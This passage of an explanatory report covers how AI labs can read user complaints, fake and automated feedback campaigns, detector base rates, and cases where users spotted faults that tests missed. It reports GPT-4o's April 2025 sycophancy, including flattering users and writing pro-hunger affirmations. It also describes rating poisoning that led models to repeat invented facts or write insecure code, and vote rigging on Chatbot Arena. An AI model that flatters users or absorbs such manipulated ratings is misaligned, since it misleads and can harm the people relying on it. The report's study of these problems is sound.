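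Counting upvotes instead of posts may not solve this. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that about 20 percent of raters supply roughly 80 percent of the ratings on Community Notes, where volunteers on the social network X rate notes that add context to posts.

A lab can remove some of the distortion by counting each account once. If 500 people write 20 posts each, the lab counts 500 complainants instead of 10,000. This doesn't correct for differences between people who chose to post and people who didn't.

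But unequal posting doesn't prove bias. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the 10 percent of American Twitter users who wrote 80 percent of the tweets differed only modestly from other users in their attitudes on many subjects. In Meng's formula, a low response rate doesn't matter if responding is unrelated to opinion. A few prolific users could, for example, represent everyone fairly well on whether a model has become slower but very badly on whether it should sound more affectionate.

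### Who stays silent

In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) studied what separates people who post from people who don't. They recruited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in six private Reddit communities. Only 331 of the participants commented, but the researchers surveyed everyone weekly, so they also heard from those who never did.

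The silent members were more likely to find the discussions toxic, disrespectful and unconstructive. Among people who commented, those who saw the discussions as toxic wrote more, and so did those who thought the group's views were further from their own. Toxicity therefore seems to discourage some people from commenting and prompt others to comment more. People whose earlier comments had scored well in upvotes also tended to comment more the next day.

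Oswald and colleagues also tried to even out participation. Offering members of two communities $2 for each day they commented narrowed the gap, but by less than one might expect from such a generous payment. Reminding people to be civil made no detectable difference.

The participants were discussing politics, not software, but the results make it risky to assume that silent users are content. Some may dislike a change as much as the protesters do but not want to join a hostile thread. Others may like the change but expect to be attacked for saying so. The lab can't tell from the thread which group is larger.

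### How loud minorities mislead readers

People who read an angry thread tend to overestimate how many people are behind it. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what share of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. Across three studies, the average guess was about 41 percent, while the measured figure was 3.1 percent. Those accounts produced a third of all content on the site, toxic or not, and participants came close to that figure, guessing 38 percent.

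People misjudge the most extreme behaviour by much more than ordinary rudeness, so the size of the mistake depends on what counts as severely toxic. The 3.1 percent covers accounts with at least one comment that Google's software estimates nine in ten people would find toxic. If the threshold is five in ten, the share rises to 33 percent and the average guess is only about 8 points too high.

Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, argue that the norms people see on social media tend to be more extreme than the norms offline, so users come away with a false idea of what others think. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes research suggesting that this false impression can spread to people who don't use social media, and even to legislators. One remedy the researchers propose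 is to display how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it, which would show how large the silent audience is.

A lab engineer who spends a day reading 500 furious messages may judge the amount of anger correctly and still overestimate the number of angry users. Lee and colleagues found that telling people the real figures made them less pessimistic about their fellow citizens, so it may help to begin any summary of complaints with the number of separate accounts that complained and the number of active users.

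### What the volume of complaints can show

Although a count of complaints can't reveal what share of users are unhappy, a change in the count may show that something has happened. Suppose a lab usually receives 300 complaints a day about its model's tone, and after an update it receives 3,000. The total depends on three things:

complaints = number of users × share who are unhappy × complaints per unhappy user

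If the number of users hasn't changed, a larger share of them may be unhappy, unhappy users may be complaining more often, or both. Sometimes the lab can rule out the first as the whole explanation. If earlier surveys found 15 percent of users unhappy with the tone, growth in that share can't fully explain a tenfold rise in complaints, because the share would have to reach 150 percent. Unhappy users must also be complaining more often, perhaps because they feel more strongly or because a campaign has urged them to.

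The first week after earlier updates is a better baseline for complaints than a quiet week, because some people complain after any update. A lab with a growing user base should also count complaints per active user, or it will mistake growth for rising anger.

Publicity can raise the number of complaints even when the product hasn't changed. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) tracked the side effects that patients and doctors reported to the national monitoring centre. The centre received about 6 reports a month before any news coverage, about 25 a month around the time of a few newspaper articles, and about 79 a month when the evening television news covered the story. By then patients had been on the new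 pills for months, so the switch itself doesn't explain the timing.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a treatment to harm them notice ordinary symptoms and blame the treatment. The reports can't show how much of the rise this effect explains. Usually fewer than one in ten adverse reactions is reported to a national database, so the broadcasts may also have prompted people to report problems they already had. A news story about a chatbot becoming "lazy" could likewise lead some users to look for faults and others to report faults they had already noticed.

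The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that nobody can use its database of side-effect reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Publicity affects who reports, many cases never reach the agency, and some reach it twice. The FDA still collects the reports because they can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for.

A new kind of complaint can stand out to a lab even when the total barely changes. If a lab receives 2,000 complaints a day and 15 of them suddenly describe the model switching languages mid-answer, those 15 fall into a category that used to be empty.

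Publicity can also prompt a kind of complaint that was rare before. After the New Zealand broadcasts mentioned suicidal thoughts, reports of them rose from less than one a month to 24. It therefore matters whether the first complaints arrived before or after the post or article that publicised the problem. Reports from 15 users who describe the same fault in their own words before it is publicised are better evidence than reports from 1,500 users the day after.

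MacKrill and colleagues also tracked symptoms that the broadcasts had not mentioned. These rose too, but mostly by less. Reports of dizziness, for example, went from 0.2 a month to 7. A lab can make the same comparison by tracking complaints about features the update didn't change. If an update changes only the model's tone and complaints about image generation double, general bad feeling is probably inflating every category. Complaints about tone would then have to much more than double before they pointed to the update itself.

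## How is fake or automated feedback produced, and how can it be detected?

Unequal posting rates distort a count of complaints even when every complaint comes from a real person, and fake complaints distort it further. Contractors have filed comments in the names of people who knew nothing about them, and software can now write thousands of messages with almost no wording in common. Most of what investigators know about fake feedback comes from government proceedings. Two cases show how people produce it and how hard it is to prove.

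### Eighteen million fake comments on net neutrality

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal. Of the fake comments against repeal, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million, and investigators could not identify the source of another 1.6 million. These two groups make up the 9.3 million comments under false identities mentioned earlier.

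Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the industry's campaign, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. Its organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Law & Crime quotes an email in which an industry executive and former FCC chairman said Pai could then "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". The FCC was legally barred from counting comments as votes, but the organisers expected the number to help in public argument.

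The group paid firms called lead generators, which gather people's contact details and sell them to advertisers, to collect the comments. Most of the comments were supposed to come from websites that offered people a reward, such as a discounted children's film, in exchange for personal information. An invitation to join the campaign would appear beside the offer, and anyone who accepted would have a comment sent in their name. If the firms had done this, the mass comment campaign would have had careless but real participants.

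The firms hired to collect public comments made up people's consent. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* follows one chain of contracts in which Broadband for America hired a consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm that BuzzFeed identified as LCX Digital. The advertising firm claimed that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part, but none of them had agreed. It had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database dumped online, and had reused most of the rest from a campaign it had worked on a year earlier. Elsewhere in the campaign, a comment carried the name of a New York man who had died seven years before.

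James's office found that the organisers had ignored warning signs. But it found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and it did not conclude that they had broken New York law. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported that LCX and two others later settled for $615,000.

The three firms that settled first had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns and helped produce over a million comments for the EPA and other regulators. This weakens Judge-Lord's finding that astroturfing is rare in rulemaking, because he identified campaigns by their text, and a form letter with invented signatures reads the same as one with real ones.

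Working alone, without a mailing list or contractors, the student nearly matched a $4.2 million campaign. Invented names are easier to produce than stolen ones, but also easier to expose, because an investigator can check whether anyone with that name lives at the address. A comment that uses a real person's name and address passes that check, so the investigator has to ask the person whether they wrote it.

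### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while it usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item.

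Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the region's gas utility, but he did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates". If each email came from a different person, about 4 percent of the people contacted responded.

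Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* quotes a sponsored article in which Klink said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and had met its targets early in both rounds of outreach. The total is a poor measure of public feeling because the contract had fixed it in advance, though the guarantee does not show that anybody forged a message.

The agency's staff became suspicious partly because one email thanked the executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages under different names also came from a single CiviClick address, although a platform that sends letters for real people might do the same. The staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether they had written. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about it.

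Three denials in five replies give only a very rough estimate of the share of false senders. The 95 percent range runs from roughly 15 percent to 95 percent, or from about 3,000 false emails to about 19,000. Shares outside that range are excluded because they would make the result too unlikely. If 15 percent of the senders were false, three or more denials in five replies would happen only about one time in 40, and three or fewer would be about as rare if 95 percent were false. With 60 denials in 100 replies, the range would have been about 50 to 70 percent.

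Even the wide range assumes that the five people who replied were typical of the 167 who did not. Someone who never wrote might reply out of alarm, or might delete the agency's message as spam. Someone who clicked through a campaign's text message months earlier might have forgotten. Without any assumption about the 167, the agency knew only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 people would have denied writing.

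A Sierra Club campaigner later reached four more people on the list, and all four denied writing comments, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). Combining the two counts would give stronger evidence, with seven denials in nine replies, but it isn't safe to do so because the Sierra Club supported the rules and chose whom to call.

CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Clevinger also denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Klink described the emails as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. He said the platform made it easy for residents to tell the board what they thought about the cost.

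People retelling the story have overstated the evidence. When associations of California cities and counties wrote to the legislature in support of a bill on AI comments, they said that "many" of the people contacted had not known about the messages, but the actual number was three. They also said that AI had written the emails, which nobody has established.

### Did the emails change the vote?

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The vote was 7–5, so it would have gone the other way if two members had changed their minds. But the members had plenty of other reasons to vote no.

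Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), written by a supporter of the rules straight after the meeting, described a coordinated campaign by SoCalGas and others that falsely presented the rules as a ban on gas appliances. The US Attorney for the region had threatened the board with legal action in a letter. More than 200 people signed up to speak, and the opponents among them included estate agents, a restaurant association and officials from local cities. One member who voted no said she wanted to let the market decide. Another said some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town". He may have been referring to the emails, or equally to constituents he had met in person.

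The board sent the rules back to a committee. Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun. Without a subpoena, outsiders cannot see CiviClick's records of who agreed to what, and the net neutrality case shows that even a contractor's records may be invented. New York's investigators could prove that the consent was false only after comparing LCX's list with the stolen database.

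### Organised is not the same as fake

For a head count, what matters is whether the named person exists and agreed to send the message, whoever chose the words.

| Message | Does the named person exist? | Did they agree to send it? | Who wrote it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form letter from a campaign group | Yes | Yes | The group |
| Complaint drafted with a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Software, at the person's request |
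| LCX's net neutrality comments | Yes | No | The campaign |
| The student's net neutrality comments | No | No | The student |

People have good reasons to use AI when they write to an institution. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, asked participants to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with help from a language model. Those who had help found the task easier, whatever their level of education, and reviewers rated their comments higher. But they did not feel they understood the policy any better than those without help. A well-argued comment is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that its sender has thought hard about the subject, but it is not evidence that the sender is fake.

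Real people can also end up sending something they don't believe. In August 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities was texting Californians about a proposed merger between the film companies Paramount and Warner Bros., which the state's Attorney General was trying to block. Its website offered to write to him for visitors. Rachel Antell, who opposed the merger, recounted in The Contrarian that she typed one sentence thanking him for fighting it, and the site's AI tool turned this into a letter asking him to drop his opposition. *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (Antell, 2026) reports that the group's spokesperson admitted this "should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards.

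The group rejects the charge of astroturfing. Its spokesperson told The Intercept (2026) that there were "hundreds of real people participating" and later told Antell that thousands had taken part. Both statements could be true, but they don't answer the objection, because a real participant's name isn't evidence of their opinion if the software may have reversed that opinion.

An earlier campaign by the same group, run with the camera company Flock, had a simpler bias. Residents of Knox County, Tennessee, received texts asking them to speak up for Flock's licence-plate cameras. One resident told Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, that the site would draft an email for her only if she said she supported the cameras. Letters from such a site could all be genuine and still not show how opinion was divided, because the site would produce only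 supportive ones even if nine in ten visitors were opposed. The county commission voted to cancel the contract despite the campaign.

California has tried to write the distinction between help and fraud into law. SB 1159, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own messages if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person" (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The ban covers only fakes made with AI, so it would not apply to copying names out of a stolen database, as LCX did, or to the Southern California emails if Clevinger is right that nobody used AI to write them. It also doesn't cover complaints to a company.

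### Matching the text

The usual first step in checking a large batch of messages is to find those with nearly the same wording. Software cuts each message into overlapping sequences of, say, three words. "The new version ignores my instructions" gives "the new version", "new version ignores", "version ignores my" and "ignores my instructions". The software then compares two messages by dividing the number of sequences they share by the number of different sequences that appear in either:

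similarity = sequences in both messages / sequences in at least one of them

Suppose two messages have 20 three-word sequences each and share 15. Each has 5 that the other lacks, so there are 15 + 5 + 5 = 25 different sequences, and the similarity is 15/25 = 0.6. Identical messages score 1, and messages that share no sequences score 0. An analyst picks a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and puts any pair above it into the same group. Comparing every pair among 100,000 messages would take about five billion comparisons, so the software first reduces each message to a short numerical fingerprint and compares only messages with similar fingerprints.

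The method saves a lot of reading. The White House (2024) described one agency's tool that reduced 300,000 comments on a proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones. The method also catches lightly edited copies. If a message has 20 sequences, changing one word in the middle alters only three of them. The two versions then share 17 of 23 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.74.

Comparing three-word sequences fails when copied messages are edited more heavily. If software swaps every third word for a synonym, no three-word sequence survives and the similarity drops to zero, although a human reader would see at once that the two messages say the same thing. Analysts can catch these messages by looking for repeated sentence patterns, or by using a language model to compare meanings instead of words. But comparing meanings can also flag genuine feedback, because a thousand users who independently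 notice the same fault will also write messages that mean the same thing.

Short messages cause the opposite problem. "Bring back the old model" contains only three sequences of three words, and thousands of people could type it without having seen it elsewhere. A lab should treat matching text as a sign of a common source only when the text is so long or odd that people are unlikely to write it independently. A shared spelling mistake in a 200-word complaint is far better evidence of copying than a shared slogan.

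Removing duplicates is also different from removing fakes. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* describes an analysis of the net neutrality comments that discarded the likely fakes and kept about 800,000. Up to 99 percent of those supported the existing rules. But the Attorney General's figures leave roughly 4 million comments that her office did not count as fake, so the analysis must have discarded about 3 million of them, presumably including many form letters that real people had chosen to sign. The 99 percent figure describes people who wrote in their own words, and those who signed form letters may have felt differently.

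### Timing, accounts and asking the senders

The timing of messages can show that a machine delivered them. In the net neutrality proceeding, 75,000 comments repeatedly arrived in the same second, which wouldn't happen if people were filing them individually. But an advocacy group that spent a week collecting signatures and then uploaded them together would cause the same spike. Reactions from separate people usually build up and fade over hours, following the time zones where they live. A popular video or an email to a mailing list can also cause a steep rise, so an analyst should look for such a trigger before blaming software.

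Shared details can link accounts that appear to be separate. The messages may come from one internet address, the email addresses may follow the same pattern, or the accounts may all have been created on the same afternoon. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the Southern California agency's staff looked at this kind of data, along with patterns in the language, before they contacted anybody. Shared details can also have innocent explanations. For example, thousands of students at a university may share one internet address.

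A lab can run a better version of this test than an agency can, at least on complaints sent through its own app, because it can see whether the person has used the model. Suppose 10,000 accounts complain that an update has ruined their work, and 4,000 of them have not opened the new version. Those 4,000 may be sincere people repeating what they have read, but their complaints aren't first-hand evidence of a fault. The lab usually can't check posts on a social network or signatures on a petition this way, because it has no account to look up.

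The most direct check is to ask the people named on the messages whether they sent them. This works best on a random sample, because picking the most suspicious messages would exaggerate the share of fakes. The sample also has to be large, since few people may reply. At the Southern California agency's response rate of about 3 percent, getting 100 replies would have required about 3,400 enquiries. It would also help to ask a comparison group of people who certainly did write. If 5 percent of them have forgotten doing so, the lab should expect about 5 percent of replies to be denials even when every message is real.

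In other disputes, even a few replies have exposed forged messages. Takemura describes two North Carolina county commissioners who answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not written to them. In the Bay Area, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments filed in their names. Each reply shows that one message was forged, but not how many others were.

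Checking identities also discourages honest people from commenting. Two civil liberties groups opposed SB 1159 partly for this reason. According to *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Oakland Privacy argued that officials could not accurately tell human comments from machine-made ones without invading commenters' privacy, and the First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency might ignore a real person by declaring them an AI. Nader Afzalan, a planning researcher quoted in Planning Magazine, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. A lab could similarly confirm that a complaint comes from an active account without showing the name to the staff who read it.

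### Can readers recognise machine-written text?

In 2019 Michael Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, tested whether a federal website would detect machine-written comments. Idaho had asked permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, and the public could comment online. Weiss used an early language model from OpenAI to write just over a thousand comments of 75 to 100 words. Most opposed the change, but some were supportive or neutral, and some described invented family experiences. The site blocked one of the internet addresses Weiss used and accepted comments from the others. By the time he stopped, his comments made up more than half of the 1,810 the site had received, and he then withdrew them. When he asked people to sort a selection of comments into human-written and machine-written, they did no better than guessing.

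In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a larger experiment, sending more than 30,000 emails on six political issues to over 7,000 state legislators (*The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, 2023). People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the rest. Legislators' offices answered the machine-written emails less often, but the difference was under two percentage points. This shows that staff were not filtering out machine-written mail, though they may still have recognized it, since an office that answers every email politely would reply equally often to both kinds even if its staff could tell them apart.

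Both experiments used models that are now very old. Newer models write more fluently, but many readers have also had years of practice. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues gave 300 articles to five people who often used language models for writing. Their majority vote was wrong about only one. But these readers had whole articles and were looking for machine writing. A two-sentence complaint gives a reader much less evidence, and an employee clearing a queue of 5,000 tickets will not study each one.

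Even recognizing AI-written text perfectly would not show which feedback is fake, because many real users write with AI. People who complain to an AI lab are likely to have a chatbot at hand.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Any automatic detector makes mistakes, and when fakes are rare, most of its accusations can fall on real people. Suppose a lab receives 100,000 messages and 5 percent of them are automated, meaning that no real user chose to send them. Its detector catches 90 percent of the automated messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones:

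| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Genuine | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |
| All messages | 9,250 | 90,750 | 100,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 9,250 flagged messages, or 49 percent, are fake. If the lab deleted every flagged message, it would remove more real messages than fake ones.

Updating the odds gives the same answer. Before the detector runs, the odds that a message is automated are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A flag is 18 times as likely for an automated message as for a genuine one (90 percent against 5 percent), so the odds after a flag are 18 to 19, just under even.

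The same detector's flags would be much more reliable if automated messages were common. If half of the 100,000 messages were automated, it would flag 45,000 of them and 2,500 genuine ones, so about 95 percent of its flags would be right. To judge a flag, a lab therefore needs both the detector's advertised accuracy and an estimate of how common fakes are in that batch, which it can get by checking a random sample by hand.

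A second clue helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose that 60 percent of automated messages come from accounts less than a week old, compared with 3 percent of genuine ones. Automated messages are then 20 times as likely as genuine ones to come from a new account, and the odds that a flagged message from a new account is automated are about 19 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. The true figure is lower if the clues overlap. For example, new users might write in a style that the detector tends to flag, and the lab would then be counting the same evidence twice.

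The results are far worse if the detector looks for AI-written text and the lab treats every flagged message as fake. Suppose that 30 percent of the 95,000 genuine users drafted their complaints with a chatbot, and that the detector is perfect at recognising AI text. It would flag the complaints of 28,500 genuine users along with the 5,000 automated messages, so only 15 percent of the flagged messages would be fake. Improving the detector would not help, because it already recognises AI text without error.

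Flags are usually safer for choosing which messages to examine than for choosing which to delete. A flagged message that describes a reproducible fault is still worth testing. Flags matter more when the lab wants to know how many people object. The lab can then report the count with and without the flagged messages, and if both counts lead to the same decision, it doesn't need to determine which messages were real.

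### Rigged rankings and poisoned ratings

People read written complaints and may suspect that some are fake. But labs also collect votes and ratings, which contain no text to examine and sometimes affect a model without anyone looking at them.

Public rankings of AI models often rely on votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, and the site ranks the models from these votes. Hiding the models' names is supposed to prevent favouritism. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer more than 95 percent of the time and vote accordingly. In an offline simulation, about a thousand such votes were enough to change the ranking if the site had no defences against bots. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot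 Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min et al., 2025) found that a few hundred well-chosen votes could raise a model's position, even against a record of about 1.7 million genuine votes.

So small a number of votes can change a model's rank because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. A drop of one or two places after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update made the model worse. A large fall in the score is much harder to fake. Huang's team worked with the site's developers on defences that make large-scale cheating more expensive.

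Manipulated ratings can do more lasting damage when a lab trains its model on them. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Almog Hilel and colleagues found that a single user could change what a model told other users, using only ordinary prompts and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. After training on the ratings, the model was more likely to repeat invented facts or write insecure code. They tested this on models they trained themselves. A commercial lab may filter its ratings or mix them with so much other data that one person's effect disappears, but outsiders cannot check.

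Ratings from a coordinated group are harder to deal with than ratings from a bot. Suppose that 3,000 subscribers who miss an older model's warmth agree to press thumbs-down on every cool answer the new one gives. No detector of fake accounts should flag them, because they are real users giving sincere ratings. But if the lab trains on raw totals, they will pull the model towards their taste at the expense of millions of users who rarely rate anything. The lab could reduce their influence by limiting how much each account can contribute, or by using ratings only on answers it picked at random. It could also compare a model trained with the new ratings against one trained without them before releasing either.

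## When have users' complaints revealed faults that a lab's own tests missed?

Ratings can mislead a lab even when nobody has tampered with them. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both released changes that passed internal tests, then learned from users' complaints that something was wrong.

### The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them when it should not have, and many users posted screenshots. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects several. One user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT assured them that this wasn't wrong. It called another user, who had compared a vase to a photograph, "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". When someone complained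 about the flattery, ChatGPT praised their self-awareness. A user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

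An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share drops to 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training then makes flattery more likely. This happens even though the scores from each signal are the same and the main signal still counts for more than half of the total.

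OpenAI's tests before launch did not detect the sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

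The A/B test had a different weakness. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn approval should earn more of it whether or not its answers have improved, so the good result was weak evidence of improvement. Each tester also saw only their own conversations, where a compliment may seem deserved. When hundreds of people post screenshots, they can see that ChatGPT is calling everyone brilliant.

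OpenAI's expert testers try out each new model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and a few said that this one "felt" slightly off. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite their impressions, because the numbers were favourable and the users who tried it had liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

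After the launch, the company monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It has not disclosed how much the public complaints contributed to that conclusion. It began the rollback on Monday, four days after the first users received the update.

OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models early. Because volunteers select themselves, the phase would be better for finding faults than for measuring what most users want.

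The thumbs-up ratings in April recorded only whether users liked an answer. They were presumably sincere, and some users grew attached enough to GPT-4o to protest later when OpenAI retired it. But the screenshots were better evidence about sycophancy because anyone could read the answers and judge whether they were absurd.

Users have found it harder to judge whether the sycophancy has gone away. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* (September 2026) reported that users found newer versions less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but that Reddit users disagreed over whether AI had become less sycophantic. Milder flattery gives users fewer absurd replies to screenshot, so a fall in complaints could mean that OpenAI had fixed the fault or that the fault had become less obvious.

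### A vague complaint that led to goblins

A reward signal also led OpenAI's later models to use the words "goblin" and "gremlin" unusually often. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it had become overly familiar, and OpenAI investigated. A safety researcher who kept seeing the two words suggested adding them to the review. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent.

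The company apparently wasn't very concerned at first, but the habit returned in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company traced it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded mentions of such creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so it had the habit too.

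The users had reported an overfamiliar tone, which is hard to measure. Somebody inside the company found a symptom that was easy to count, too many goblins, which the users had not reported. A vague complaint can therefore be worth investigating, although the lab may find something the users did not have in mind.

### Claude's hidden faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported that its answers had become worse or less consistent. Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes:

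- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A faulty server setting corrupted some answers. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, interfered with how Claude Haiku 3.5 chose its next word. This lasted almost two weeks.

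Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the bugs produced different symptoms on each at different rates, so the reports "didn't point to any single cause". The company also admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

An average can hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a bug affects 5 percent of requests and cuts the model's success rate on them from 80 percent to 60. The overall rate falls by one point, to 79 percent. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lab would probably attribute the drop to chance. Users who hit the bug would see twice as many failures as before. If the lab ran its test on servers without the bug, it would see no drop.

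The share of requests affected also depends on the period measured. In a notice quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Anthropic reported that the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests between August 5 and September 4, with the impact growing from August 29. That is compatible with 16 percent in the worst hour, but someone working in that hour would find "a small percentage" hard to believe.

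In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), an angry blogger complained that Opus 4.1 lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words, and that Anthropic was treating the model as unaffected. The blogger also suggested that Anthropic might have lowered quality on purpose to cope with demand. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and outsiders cannot check this. But it did list Opus 4.1 among the models with corrupted answers in late August. The report that the model was failing deserved testing even if the accusation about motive was wrong.

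Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, thought this was not enough. He saw no sign of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code, and objected that the company was relying even more heavily on evaluations of the model's answers.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

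Seven months later Anthropic had to explain another decline, this time in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
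| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Developers who connected directly to the same model had none of these problems. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the faults.

The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trials by staff. It appeared only in sessions resumed after sitting idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Once engineers were looking for it, they still needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

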